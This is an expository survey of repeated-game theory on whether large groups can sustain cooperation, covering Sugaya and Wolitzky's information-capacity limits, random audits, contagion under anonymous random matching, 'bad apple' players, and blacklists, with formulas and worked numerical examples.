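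Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* proves that under collective punishment, players in large groups behave almost as if there were no future if 1/(1 − δ) grows more slowly than exp(N^(1−ρ)) for some ρ > 0. The result holds whenever players' mistakes are independent and no mistake is too rare. It covers every equilibrium in which the players' future payoffs move together in fixed proportions, including those that split the group into two camps, one gaining whenever the other loses. Letting everybody see the result of every player's action would not help, because the group would use that information only to choose between punishing everyone and punishing no one, and a yes-or-no announcement is enough for that.

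Sugaya and Wolitzky read the result as support for Hume's view that the fear of "the abandoning of the whole project" cannot hold a large group together. The large groups that do cooperate usually punish individuals. Their example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors its members' sales, and producers who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Some of these penalties rely on the law, so this example doesn't show that targeted punishment alone can sustain cooperation in such a large group. But the federation's members do not seem to comply out of fear of a price war.

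### Fixed patience and a growing crowd

The anti-folk theorems for fixed patience are proved by showing that most players become negligible as the population grows. Green (1980), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, studied the kind of collusion George Stigler described, which depends on firms noticing when a rival cheats. He showed that such collusion fails in a market with many firms because no single firm is visible enough, unless the available information is extraordinarily precise. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, extended the argument to games in which each player's payoff depends on that player's own action and an aggregate outcome. Both assumed that a small change in the distribution of actions produces only a small change in the distribution of signals.

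That assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and later work derived it from mistakes by individual players. Suppose that each player's action produces an individual result with some randomness, independently of the other players, and that the public signal depends only on these results. In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996) found that, among yes-or-no signals, simple majority rule gives players the most influence on average. The chance that one voter decides a majority vote is of order 1/√N, so average influence under any yes-or-no signal is at most of that order. They also found that the number of players with more than a given amount of influence has an upper limit that does not depend on N.

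*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that the difficulty can remain even when each player is observed separately. In its model, one large player faces many small ones and observes each of them with noise. If the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria approach those of a game with a continuum of small players. For example, a government that can only raise or lower one tax rate cannot reward or penalise a million citizens individually, even if it observes each of them separately. *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1998) extended the results of Green and Sabourian to signals and strategies that distinguish between individuals, and showed that all these results follow from limits on the number of pivotal players.

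Sugaya and Wolitzky's one-bit signal, which reports whether all N players cooperated, works at any population size only if nobody makes mistakes. If each player slips 5% of the time, a defection changes the signal only when none of the others slips. This happens 38% of the time with 20 players and 0.6% of the time with 100. Replacing the signal with a majority vote would slow this decline but not stop it. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, for a given discount factor δ, the number of bits needed each period grows in proportion to N.

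### Measuring what a signal can reveal

To state this result exactly, Sugaya and Wolitzky borrow two quantities from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. Let X be the list of all the players' individual results in a period and Y the signal that follows. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(x, y) log [Pr(y | x)/Pr(y)],

where the sum runs over all combinations of results x and signals y. It measures how much, on average, seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the results. A signal that reveals the outcome of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Sugaya and Wolitzky use natural logarithms, in which one bit equals 0.693.

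In the group of 20 with separate alarms, announcing whether any alarm went off gives 0.94 bits of information about the 20 alarms together, but only 0.033 bits about any one of them.

Mutual information depends on how people behave, since a signal reveals little about players who always do the same thing. The channel capacity C is the largest mutual information that any pattern of behaviour could produce, so it depends only on the monitoring system. C cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals, so a signal with 1,024 possible values carries at most ten bits.

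The theorem concerns the players' average temptation. A player's temptation is the most that player could gain per period by systematically replacing some prescribed actions with others, if nobody reacted. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get in a period, and let r be the smallest probability of any individual result, whatever the player does. In every Nash equilibrium, the average temptation across players is at most

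κB √((δ/(1 − δ)) × (C/N)), where κ = √2 (1 − 2r)/r.

If (1 − δ)N/C becomes large, this limit goes to zero and cooperation disappears. Players must therefore be patient relative to the information per player, C/N, which may be very small even when C is large.

When g = ℓ = 1, defecting gains a player exactly 1 per period whatever the others do, so the average temptation equals the share of choices that are cooperative. That share is also the group's average payoff, so the theorem's limit on temptation is a limit on the payoff too. The payoff range B is 3, because payoffs run from −1 for a player who is cheated to 2 for a lone defector. If r = 0.05, the average payoff cannot exceed about 76 √((δ/(1 − δ)) × (C/N)).

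The factor of 76 makes this limit loose. At δ = 0.99, it rules out the first best under a one-bit signal only when N is above about 400,000. At a hundred million players, no equilibrium payoff can exceed 0.06. The community could use its one bit to check a single randomly chosen member each period, but at the same δ this works only for groups of fewer than a hundred people. The theorem leaves open what is possible between a hundred and 400,000. It is much more useful for showing how the requirements change with N, δ and C than for predicting the exact size at which a given community would fail.

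### Why the limit holds

The proof starts with a single player, whose action can affect the signal only through that player's own result. If a change of action changes the signal a lot, the signal must therefore carry a lot of information about the result. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the detectability of a deviation is at most κ² times the mutual information between the player's result and the signal. This step requires that players sometimes make mistakes. In the one-bit example without mistakes, everybody knows in advance that all the results will be cooperative, so the signal provides no information in equilibrium, yet a single defection would change it with certainty. As r goes to 0, κ goes to infinity and the upper bound disappears. This step is also a large part of why the constant is loose. In the group of 20 where one alarm punishes everyone, the actual detectability of a defection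 is 0.40, whereas the formula's upper bound is almost 15.

Because the players' results are independent, the information the signal carries about each player separately adds up to at most the information it carries about all of them together, which is at most C. The average detectability across the N players is therefore at most κ²C/N. Monitoring one player more closely leaves less capacity for the others. Some of the capacity may also carry no information about any individual player. For example, a signal that reports only whether the number of heads in two fair coin tosses is even carries one bit about the pair and nothing about either coin.

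The last step turns detectability into incentives, using Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier square-root bound with the payoff range B in place of the payoff's variation. They explain the square root by imagining that the group reviews a player's conduct every T periods. The review matters to the player only if it comes within about 1/(1 − δ) periods. The number of bad signals in T periods varies by about √T through luck alone, so the player's conduct in one period decides the outcome with a probability of about 1/√T. The outcome is worth up to about T periods of payoff, so the incentive is about T × 1/√T = √T. At δ = 0.9999, T can be about 10,000, and the incentive is about 100 times the payoff of one period. It would be on the order of 10,000 times that payoff if the probability of deciding the outcome did not fall as T grew.

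Earlier proofs used that larger figure because they treated each period's incentives separately. Wolitzky explains that with a signal of K bits, they limit the average incentive to about √(K/N)/(1 − δ). This shows that cooperation disappears when δ is fixed and N grows. But the limit is weak for a million players with δ = 0.999 and a one-bit signal, because √(1/N)/(1 − δ) is then 1. The corresponding quantity in the newer limit is about 0.03. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that their improvement applies to average play over the whole game, so it doesn't rule out strong incentives in one particular period.

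The theorem is about how much information there is, not who has it. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it still holds if players have private observations, and even if only a mediator sees the signals and privately tells each player what to do.

The limit depends on how mistakes are related. If players interact in groups of K and noise is independent across groups but not within them, KC replaces C. When one source of noise affects the whole population, K equals N and the limit no longer depends on population size. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether some version of their results holds in intermediate cases.

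Because the theorem limits only the average strength of players' incentives, a few players can still have strong ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who chooses between high and low quality and faces N − 1 buyers who each decide whether to buy. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so a single public signal of quality is enough for any number of buyers. If the actual quality differs from what the seller intended 5% of the time, trade is possible once δ reaches 0.54, and everyone can get 0.94 of the first best. The amount of information needed therefore depends on how many players could profit from cheating.

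### Random audits

One way to divide limited information among many players is to check a few of them at random. The invented community that learned one random member's choice each period did this with a single audit. Suppose that it accurately audits A members per period instead. If nobody makes mistakes and any exposed defection still ends cooperation for ever, cooperation is an equilibrium when

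g ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) × (A/N).

With g = 1, δ = 0.99 and N = 10,000, this requires just over 101 audits per period, so each player expects an audit about once every 99 periods. A million players with the same δ need about 10,100 audits per period, which keeps the interval the same. If a million players have only the original 101 audits, each expects one about once every 9,900 periods, and δ has to be about 0.9999. The interval between audits can be about as long as the players look ahead, whatever the population. For a given δ, the information needed about each player stays the same as the group grows, and the total grows with N.

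Collective punishment does not reduce payoffs here because honest players never trigger it. If each audit gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, 101 audits would produce about five false accusations per period, and a group that punished everyone after each one would almost never cooperate.

Suppose instead that members stop cooperating only with the accused, and that the community audits 2% of its members each period, or 200 out of 10,000. An honest member is wrongly accused about once in a thousand periods, and defecting makes an accusation 19 times as likely. At δ = 0.99 and g = 1, excluding the accused for about 90 periods is enough to deter cheating. About 8% of members are then excluded at any time, and the average payoff is about 0.84, because two people cooperate only if neither is excluded. The result would be almost the same with a million members and 20,000 audits per period, but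 everyone must know whom they are dealing with and who is currently excluded.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that audits can support payoffs much closer to the first best. The public learns each player's result with probability a, independently of the others, and the results may contain mistakes. If (1 − δ) log N/a goes to zero, nearly every payoff that is better for everyone than the one-shot equilibrium is also an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. With two possible results per player, the channel capacity C is at most aN bits. In terms of capacity, the condition is that (1 − δ)N log N/C goes to zero, whereas the impossibility theorem applies when (1 − δ)N/C goes to infinity. The two conditions differ by a factor of log N, which is 9.2 for ten thousand players and 13.8 for a million.

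The logarithm comes from how the equilibrium is built. The game is divided into blocks of about 1/(1 − δ) periods. During a block, each player collects a score based on audits of that player's own results, designed so that honest play earns zero on average. The scores determine which payoffs the group aims for in the next block, so a run of bad results lowers the player's later payoff. But the next block can only raise or lower payoffs by a limited amount. If a player's score reaches that limit, further audits give that player no incentive, and the whole group has to change its behaviour until the block ends.

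The probability that this happens to a particular player falls exponentially with a/(1 − δ). With N players, the probability that it happens to at least one of them can be up to N times as large, so a/(1 − δ) has to grow faster than log N to keep that probability small. The two theorems do not show whether a different construction could avoid this requirement. The problem does not arise in the exclusion scheme above, because punishing one person hardly changes the others' incentives, but that scheme's payoff is about a sixth below the first-best.

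Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's method of shifting payoff between players would need far more patience than the block method. With many players, small changes for each player add up to a large change in the whole set of payoffs, so 1 − δ would have to be much smaller than a²/N. For 10,000 players and a = 0.01, a²/N is one hundred-millionth, while the corresponding figure for the block method, a/log N, is about one-thousandth.

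The proof relies on audits producing a separate signal about each player. If one player's actions could affect another's score, a player might gain by pushing that score to its limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether their folk theorem holds when signals about different players are mixed together. The theorem also assumes that the gain from cheating stays bounded. If firms compete on price in a market that grows with the number of firms, N, a firm that undercuts all the others gains an amount proportional to N, so a fixed audit rate fails to deter undercutting once N is large enough.

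### Prices, ratings and meetings

A larger population needs more patience unless C grows along with N. C doesn't grow when everyone relies on one aggregate signal, such as the market price in an industry, the level of pollution in a shared lake or the output of a team. If the number of possible signals is fixed, C has a fixed upper limit and 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N. The same can hold even if the signal takes infinitely many values, as a price does. Suppose a price reflects the average output of all firms on a scale from 0 to 1, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. By a standard formula from information theory, it carries less than 2.4 bits per period, whether there are ten firms or ten million.

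A rating system such as eBay's or Airbnb's adds a separate signal for each person it covers, so C/N, its capacity per user, stays roughly constant as the number of users grows. The same is true of a population whose members meet in pairs and see what their partners do. With two possible actions, each player learns one bit per period, so C is N bits. When C/N is constant, the limit on the payoff is no tighter for a million people than for ten.

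Constant information per player removes this obstacle to cooperation, but players may still be unable to use the information. At δ = 0.99, two members of a population of 10,000 who meet at random will wait about 10,000 periods to meet again, a hundred times as far as they look ahead. A cheated player knows who cheated but will almost certainly not meet that player again soon enough to retaliate, and no one else saw it happen.

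## Can strangers who do not know each other's names cooperate?

A player cheated by a stranger can retaliate by defecting against the next partner, even if the player never meets the cheater again. Economists study this indirect retaliation in a model called anonymous random matching. In each period, N players pair off at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees what their partner does but not who the partner is, and learns nothing about the other pairs. Economists use the model as a benchmark for judging what money, merchant guilds, credit bureaus and online ratings add, since a population with so little information would seem to need such institutions to cooperate.

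Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that strangers can cooperate even if each knows only their own past encounters. Everyone follows a contagion strategy, cooperating until they meet a defection and then defecting against everyone. A cheat's victim defects against an innocent partner, who then defects against others, until nobody cooperates. The cheat therefore loses the benefits of future cooperation, even though nobody learns who started the collapse.

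### How fast a defection spreads

Call a player infected after defecting or meeting a defection, and let I be the number of infected players. Each of them meets an uninfected partner with probability (N − I)/(N − 1), so in one round the number grows on average as

I → I + I(N − I)/(N − 1).

The number of infected players almost doubles each round while it is small. In a population of 100, one defection leaves 2 players infected after the first round, then 4, 8, 15, 28, 49, 74 and 93, and nearly everyone after nine rounds. A population of 10,000 takes about 17 rounds and a million about 24, because doubling the population adds only about one round. The recursion follows averages and ignores luck in who meets whom. Camera and Gioffré (2013) derived closed-form expressions for the players' payoffs during the spread in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*.

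Until the infection has spread, the cheat can go on exploiting cooperators, earning 1 + g from each. Let M be the number of cooperators the cheat can expect to exploit, counting the first victim. M is about 6.3 for 100 players, 13 for 10,000 and 19.6 for a million, always slightly less than the base-2 logarithm of N. Cheating is then worth roughly the same as earning 1 + g for M rounds and 0 afterwards, an average payoff of (1 − δ^M)(1 + g). Cooperating earns 1, so it is at least as good when

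δ^M ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is the condition for perfect monitoring with δ^M in place of δ, because the punishment now takes M rounds to arrive. For patient players it becomes (1 − δ)M ≤ ln(1 + 1/g). Since M grows like log N, (1 − δ) log N must stay below a constant that depends only on the temptation g. With g = 1, the lowest δ that suffices is about 0.89 for 100 players, 0.95 for 10,000 and 0.965 for a million.

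If the population N grows while δ stays fixed, contagion eventually stops deterring cheating. At δ = 0.95 and g = 1, it works in populations of up to about 16,000. No other strategy could remove the limit altogether, because the number of players affected by a defection can at most double each round. In a large enough population, a cheat therefore keeps profiting through all the rounds they care about.

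The limit is high for patient players, however. At δ = 0.99, contagion would deter cheating among 7 × 10²⁰ players. The exponential patience requirements of collective punishment come from mistakes, so they don't arise in this model, where players make none.

### Whether victims would pass the punishment on

The calculation so far shows only that nobody wants to defect first. The threat must also be credible, meaning that players who meet a defection would want to start defecting themselves. Game theorists check this with sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information. It requires each player's choice to be the best one after anything they might have seen, given consistent beliefs about what they have not seen.

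With N = 10,000, g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, a very patient player who is cheated in the first round would rather slow the contagion than spread it. Only the cheat and the victim are infected at that point, so the victim's next partner will almost certainly cooperate. Defecting against that partner gains 0.5 and raises the number of infected players to four. Cooperating for one more round keeps it at three, which delays the collapse by log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 rounds. The victim can earn 1.5 per round by exploiting cooperators until the collapse, so the delay is worth about 0.62, which is more than the 0.5 gained by defecting immediately.

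Kandori solved this by assuming a large ℓ. A victim who cooperates risks meeting another infected player and losing ℓ, so the victim prefers to defect if ℓ is big enough. But the risk is tiny early in a contagion, so in the example ℓ would have to be about 1,200 times the payoff from mutual cooperation. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that the required loss becomes implausibly large as N grows.

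Victims are unwilling to punish only for some payoffs, and only when players are too patient. If g is above about 0.71, a victim loses more by cooperating for one round than it gains by delaying the spread of defection, at any δ. With g = 0.5, contagion is an equilibrium among 10,000 players when δ is between about 0.92 and 0.98. Players would cheat if δ were lower, and victims would not punish if it were higher.

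### Random restarts and separate threads

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows two ways to make contagion credible for every g and ℓ, provided players are patient enough. In the simpler one, everyone sees the result of a public lottery after each period. With probability s, play continues as before, and with probability 1 − s, everyone disregards the past and returns to cooperation.

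The proof depends on how a player's incentives change as contagion spreads. Infecting one more person hurts a player only in later rounds when the player meets somebody who would otherwise still be cooperating. The more players are already infected, the fewer such meetings there are, so defecting becomes more attractive with every infection. If the lottery makes a player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting when nobody is infected, the player is willing to cooperate before any defection and strictly prefers to defect after one.

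Such a lottery always exists for patient players because their incentives depend on δ and s only through the product δs. Players discount each future round of punishment by δ, and punishment continues without a restart with probability s. In the example with g = 0.5, players are indifferent when δs is about 0.918. If δ = 0.999, a restart chance of about 8% per period gives this value. A contagion then lasts about 12 periods on average, and would still last about 12 if players were even more patient. The length of punishment adjusts to offset patience, as it does in a group that reacts to a shared alarm.

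The other repair needs no public lottery, only players who can count periods. They divide the game into K threads, the first made up of periods 1, K + 1, 2K + 1 and so on, the next of periods 2, K + 2, 2K + 2 and so on. They treat each thread as a separate game, so a defection in one has no effect on the others. Consecutive rounds of a thread are K periods apart, so players discount by δ^K from one round to the next. With δ = 0.999 and 50 threads, this is 0.951, well inside the range where contagion is credible. The punishment lasts forever, but it affects only one period in 50. Like restarts, which shorten the punishment, threads keep it severe enough to deter defection without giving victims too much reason to protect the cooperation that remains.

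Both repairs keep the payoff at exactly 1 as long as nobody errs. Ellison also considered players who, in each period, independently defect by accident with a small probability. He proved that with restarts, for any given N, patient players cooperate almost all the time if the error rate is low enough. Without restarts, accidents eventually end cooperation in each thread permanently. The payoff still approaches 1 if δ goes to 1 first and the error rate then goes to 0. As δ rises, the players can use more threads, which keeps the discount factor within each thread about the same. Rarer errors then delay the collapse of each thread until it has little effect on the discounted payoff.

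In both cases N is fixed before the error rate becomes small, so the result does not cover a large population with a given error rate. If 10,000 players each make a mistake once in a thousand periods, about ten make one every period, and after a restart defection spreads to half the population in eight or nine rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that with any fixed error rate, players must be far more patient to cooperate than they must be under contagion without errors.

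### Games where punishing hurts the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes gains something at the time. In many exchanges between buyers and sellers, punishing brings no such gain. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) uses a game in which a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. If the seller provides high quality, the buyer gets 2 from the expensive product and 1 from the cheap one. If the seller provides low quality, the buyer gets −1 from the expensive product and 0 from the cheap one. The seller always earns 1 more by providing low quality.

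Suppose there are 100 sellers and 100 buyers, and one seller cheats in the first period. The cheated buyer knows that 99 of the 100 sellers will probably still provide high quality in the next period. Buying the expensive product then gives an average payoff of 1.97, compared with 0.99 for the cheap one. Switching to the cheap product would also make another seller start cheating. The buyer therefore has no reason to punish, for either current or future payoffs, so ordinary contagion fails however patient the players are.

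Deb and González-Díaz's remedy is to delay punishment. For a long opening phase, sellers provide high quality, and buyers who are cheated do not react. In a shorter middle phase, sellers provide low quality and buyers still choose the expensive product. After that, both sides cooperate as long as nobody deviates. A buyer cheated in the opening phase starts punishing when the middle phase begins.

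A seller who cheats in the first period knows that the collapse is coming, so he might as well keep cheating until the opening phase ends. A buyer who meets a cheat assumes that he began cheating in the first period, and so expects most other buyers to have met him by the end of the phase. Since most of them are about to punish anyway, she gains nothing by not punishing. The middle phase deals with the unlikely case of a buyer who met the cheat in every period and so knows that she is the only victim. The cheat doesn't know this and will keep cheating when the final phase starts. She therefore expects a collapse whatever she does, and punishes during the middle phase to avoid paying for low quality.

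These strategies come close to the efficient payoff because the middle phase is short compared with the future that patient players care about. They work in any game that has a strict one-shot equilibrium, where each player would lose by being the only one to deviate, and another pair of actions from which exactly one of the two players would gain by deviating. They can sustain payoffs close to those of many outcomes that both sides prefer to the one-shot equilibrium. Unlike Ellison's restarts, they need no adjustment when players become more patient. The communities must exceed a minimum size, because in a very small one a single buyer's restraint could still slow the collapse.

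### The general folk theorem

Contagion punishes everyone alike, so it cannot support an outcome in which some members do better than others. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that for nearly any two-player game and any fixed population of at least four, sufficiently patient players can attain the same payoffs, including unequal ones, as they could if everyone saw everything. The players need no records, public lotteries or messages other than their choices in the game.

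The proof starts by observing that the other players could always work out what any one player did by pooling their information. In the prisoner's dilemma, players experience mutual cooperation in pairs, so the total number who experience it is even. If an odd number of the other N − 1 players experienced it, the remaining player must have experienced it too, and so cooperated. Similar counts identify the player's action in the other cases.

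The players then have to use their actions to share what they saw. To send a yes-or-no message, a player takes one action for T periods and another for the next T, or the reverse, while everybody else mostly sticks to a single action. T must be long enough for the sender to meet every other player in each half. In a population of 100, meeting everyone takes about 510 periods on average, so one message takes at least a thousand. With 10,000 players, it takes almost 200,000.

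To save time, players report only on a few periods, chosen at random afterwards, which is enough to deter cheating in every period. In each long block of periods, every player also acts as arbiter for one other, raising or lowering that player's payoff in the next block according to the reports. This lets arbiters penalise cheats and compensate the players who punished them. Because players could try to garble the messages, the equilibrium includes a small chance that somebody deliberately jams them. A player who sees an odd pattern then attributes it to jamming instead of concluding that he alone knows something.

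Deb and colleagues consider their equilibrium much too complicated to describe how people behave. They present it as a benchmark. If patient players can do without institutions, then money or credit records can help only because players are impatient or because they make equilibria simpler and more robust. This benchmark requires fixing the population size N before choosing how patient players must be. For a given discount factor δ, money does help a large enough population in many games. Deb and colleagues also note that in the prisoner's dilemma, contagion works at much lower discount factors than their own construction.

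### Players who always defect

All these results assume that everyone is rational and knows that the others are. Ellison warned that one "crazy" player who always defected would undo cooperation sustained by contagion. Restarts would not help, since that player would start a new contagion after each one.

*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies large anonymous populations in which each player is independently a bad type, who always defects, with probability z. For any fixed z > 0, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium goes to 0, the mutual-defection payoff, as the population size N grows. This holds however patient the players are, even if δ rises so fast that (1 − δ)N goes to zero.

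The proof compares what a rational player earns in equilibrium with what she would earn by imitating a bad type. Suppose that g = ℓ = 1 and that n of the other players are bad. If she always defects, the population behaves as it would in equilibrium with n + 1 bad types, and she earns what a bad type earns in that population. This is at least twice what a rational player earns there, because if rational players cooperate with probability α, a bad type gets 2α from each of them, while they average at most α when they meet each other and never gain from meeting a bad type.

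Imitation is unprofitable only if one more defector substantially lowers cooperation. But rational players don't know how many bad types there are, and in a large population having n + 1 of them is almost as likely as having n. Let V be a rational player's expected payoff and Δ the largest difference that one extra bad type can make to the probability of any event. Adding a defector then lowers the expected payoff of rational players by at most Δ, so the imitator earns at least 2(V − Δ). Equilibrium requires V ≥ 2(V − Δ), and therefore

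V ≤ 2Δ.

For other payoffs, the 2 becomes (1 + g)/min(g, ℓ). If each player is bad independently, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of bad types among the other N − 1 players. Δ is roughly 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of that number, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The table shows the limit when 1% of players are bad on average. It also shows the payoff from contagion when players are very patient, which equals the probability that none of the others is bad.

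| Population | Payoff from contagion | Highest payoff the theorem allows in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | no limit |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.008 |

This result differs from the anti-folk theorems that fix δ and let N grow, because the discount factor does not appear in its limit. Better monitoring would not help either, since the argument still applies if all players can see every action, as long as they cannot punish a particular person. In an anonymous population, cooperation is a public good that benefits everyone a player might meet. A defector can lose only by reducing total cooperation, which one person hardly changes.

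Uncertainty about the number of bad players lowers the achievable payoff more than the number itself does. If everyone knows that exactly 50 of 1,000 players are bad, Sugaya and Wolitzky expect very patient players to reach a payoff of about 0.90, because a fifty-first defector would eventually show up in the totals. If each player is instead bad with an independent probability of 5%, the average number is still 50, but the payoff cannot exceed 0.12.

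Sugaya and Wolitzky extend this conclusion from the prisoner's dilemma to cartels in which a few firms, perhaps unaware that the others are colluding, always produce the quantity they would choose without an agreement. With linear demand, total industry profit goes to zero as the number of firms grows. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), they obtain a similar result for voluntary contributions to a public good, even when the group can reward specific individuals with money.

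The earlier folk theorems assume a fixed population with no bad types. When bad types are possible, the payoff from contagion falls gradually as their expected number, zN, rises. If zN is 0.1, contagion among very patient players still earns about 0.90, because nine times out of ten there is no bad type. But if z stays fixed while the population grows, zN eventually becomes too large for contagion to earn a high payoff, however patient the players are.

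### Smaller groups and lost trade

One response is to deal with fewer people. If the payoff per period does not depend on group size, as in the model so far, a fixed pair does best because each player can meet at most one bad type. Larger groups are worth having when they offer more opportunities to trade, so Sugaya and Wolitzky let the number of matches per unit of time rise with N in the earlier version of their paper.

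If the number of matches is proportional to N and the players use contagion, a group's expected payoff is proportional to N(1 − z)^N, where z is the share of bad types. This is highest when N is about 1/z. With 1% bad types, the best size is 100, and such a group has about a 37% chance of containing no bad types and cooperating. Its members have a hundredth of the trading opportunities of a community of 10,000 rational players who all trade with one another, and on average they use about a third of those, so they earn less than half a percent of that community's payoff. If trade grows only with the square root of N, the best size falls to about 50.

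Under contagion, a single bad type destroys all cooperation, so it is not the best equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky considered equilibria in which players would have no reason to deviate even if they learned how many bad types there were. In these equilibria, with g = ℓ = 1, each additional bad type must at least halve the payoff. They conjecture that patient players can come close to this limit, which would make the best group size about 200 and double the payoff compared with contagion. Either way, the best size is proportional to 1/z.

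This gives a different explanation of why people trust only a small circle. The usual explanation is that people in large groups meet too rarely to care about retaliation, so more patience should widen the circle. Here even perfectly patient people would keep to small groups, and the circle widens only as bad types become rarer. The argument for small groups is not conclusive, though, because the theorem's upper bound on the payoff per match falls like 1/√N while the number of matches grows like N. The bound alone therefore does not rule out that a larger group could always do better, and nobody knows whether an equilibrium reaches it.

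Separating into groups works because it makes some people much more likely to meet than others. A slight tendency to meet neighbours isn't enough. With g = ℓ = 1, the impossibility result still holds if the most likely pairs are up to 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely pairs.

Players who recognise their partners can also prevent bad types from spoiling their other relationships by treating each relationship as a separate game. But each pair must then meet often enough for the partners' threats against each other to matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this requires (1 − δ)N, instead of (1 − δ) log N, to be small. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that when partners meet too rarely for this, cooperation requires players who can both recognise their partners and talk to them.

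## What do names, memory and gossip add?

Players who recognise their partners can punish a cheat without punishing anyone else, so bad types do far less damage than in an anonymous population. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if everyone sees every action, the other players can hold a defector's payoff below the population average by cooperating only among themselves, and patient players can then cooperate despite a few bad types. In a large population nobody sees every action, so the outcome depends on how quickly a cheat's future partners learn what the cheat did.

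### Pairs that police themselves

Suppose players meet at random as before, but each sees who the partner is before choosing. The simplest way to use this knowledge is bilateral enforcement. Each player cooperates with a given partner until that partner defects, then defects against that partner for ever, and ignores what happens in other pairs. Two particular players meet once every N − 1 periods on average, so cheating does not pay when

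g ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

With g = 1 and δ = 0.99, this holds for up to 100 players. Bad types hardly change the calculation, because a player loses ℓ to each of them only once, then stops cooperating with them. Bilateral enforcement therefore works whenever (1 − δ)N is small.

*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) shows in a model that sufficiently patient players can cooperate even if nobody can verify the names they announce before every transaction. Since a cheat may have used someone else's name, the punishment falls on the cheat's whole community.

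### More people than anyone can track

Cooperation is harder to sustain when (1 − δ)N is large and players interact often but seldom with the same partner. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.999, players look about 1,000 periods ahead and meet a given partner about once every 10,000, so (1 − δ)N is 10. Bilateral enforcement can then deter cheating only if g is below 0.1.

For this case Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if each player is a bad type with a fixed independent probability and players cannot talk, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium goes to 0 as (1 − δ)N goes to infinity. Bad types make collective punishment useless, so players have to punish individuals. Any two players meet too rarely to do this by themselves, so third parties must learn who cheated. But each player gets only one bit of information per period, by seeing one new action, and tracking N people takes a number of bits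 proportional to N. Gathering that much takes so long that the punishment comes too late to matter.

Memory does not help, since the proof already lets players remember everything and see who met whom in the whole population. The proof also covers players who receive K extra bits of news each period, in which case cooperation disappears when (1 − δ)N/K goes to infinity. The exception is news about the person a player is about to deal with, which makes cooperation possible in a population of any size. An official record provides this kind of news.

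The theorem is a limit result, and its bound is weak for populations of moderate size. With g = ℓ = 1 and 1% bad types, the inequalities in the proof bound rational players' average payoff at about 23/√((1 − δ)N). At δ = 0.999 the bound is 0.07 for a hundred million players and 0.74 for a million, but for 10,000 it exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that when (1 − δ)N stays constant as the population grows, some cooperation is possible, though typically not the full range of payoffs that a folk theorem gives.

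The condition became sharper between drafts. In their working paper of January 2020, Sugaya and Wolitzky ruled out cooperation only when (1 − δ)√N goes to infinity. That quantity is 0.1 in the example, and they left open what happens when 1 − δ lies between about 1/N and 1/√N. Their proof added up the influence that N players can have on each bit separately, which gives a total of order k√N for k bits. A new argument from information theory reduced the total to order √(kN), because signals that carry more bits dilute each player's influence on them. The drafts of September 2020 and January 2021 have (1 − δ)N in place of (1 − δ)√N, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in 2021.

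The January 2020 paper also had a theorem, since dropped, that rules out cooperation when players make independent mistakes and (1 − δ)N^(1/4) goes to infinity. A year after that paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky listed the effect of such mistakes as an open question.

### Blacklists

Talking before they act lets partners exchange far more than one bit, which removes the bottleneck. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, each player keeps a blacklist of everyone believed to have defected against a rational partner. When two players meet, they first merge their lists, leaving out what each has heard about themselves. Each then cooperates unless their partner is on the list.

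News of a defection spreads exactly as fast as defection spreads under contagion, so with 10,000 players a cheat can again exploit about 13 people before the rest know. Unlike under contagion, though, everyone else continues to cooperate. The table compares what the two kinds of enforcement can deter at δ = 0.999 when there are no bad types.

| Population N | (1 − δ)N | Largest g that pairs alone can deter | (1 − δ) log N | Largest g that blacklists can deter |
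|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.005 | about 160 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | about 75 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.014 | about 50 |

Bad types reduce payoffs only slightly under this scheme. If 100 of the 10,000 players are bad and each exploits about 13 people, each rational player has a one-time loss of about 0.13 when ℓ = 1. Rational players' average payoff at δ = 0.999 is just under 0.99, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the 1% of meetings where the partner is bad and cooperation is impossible.

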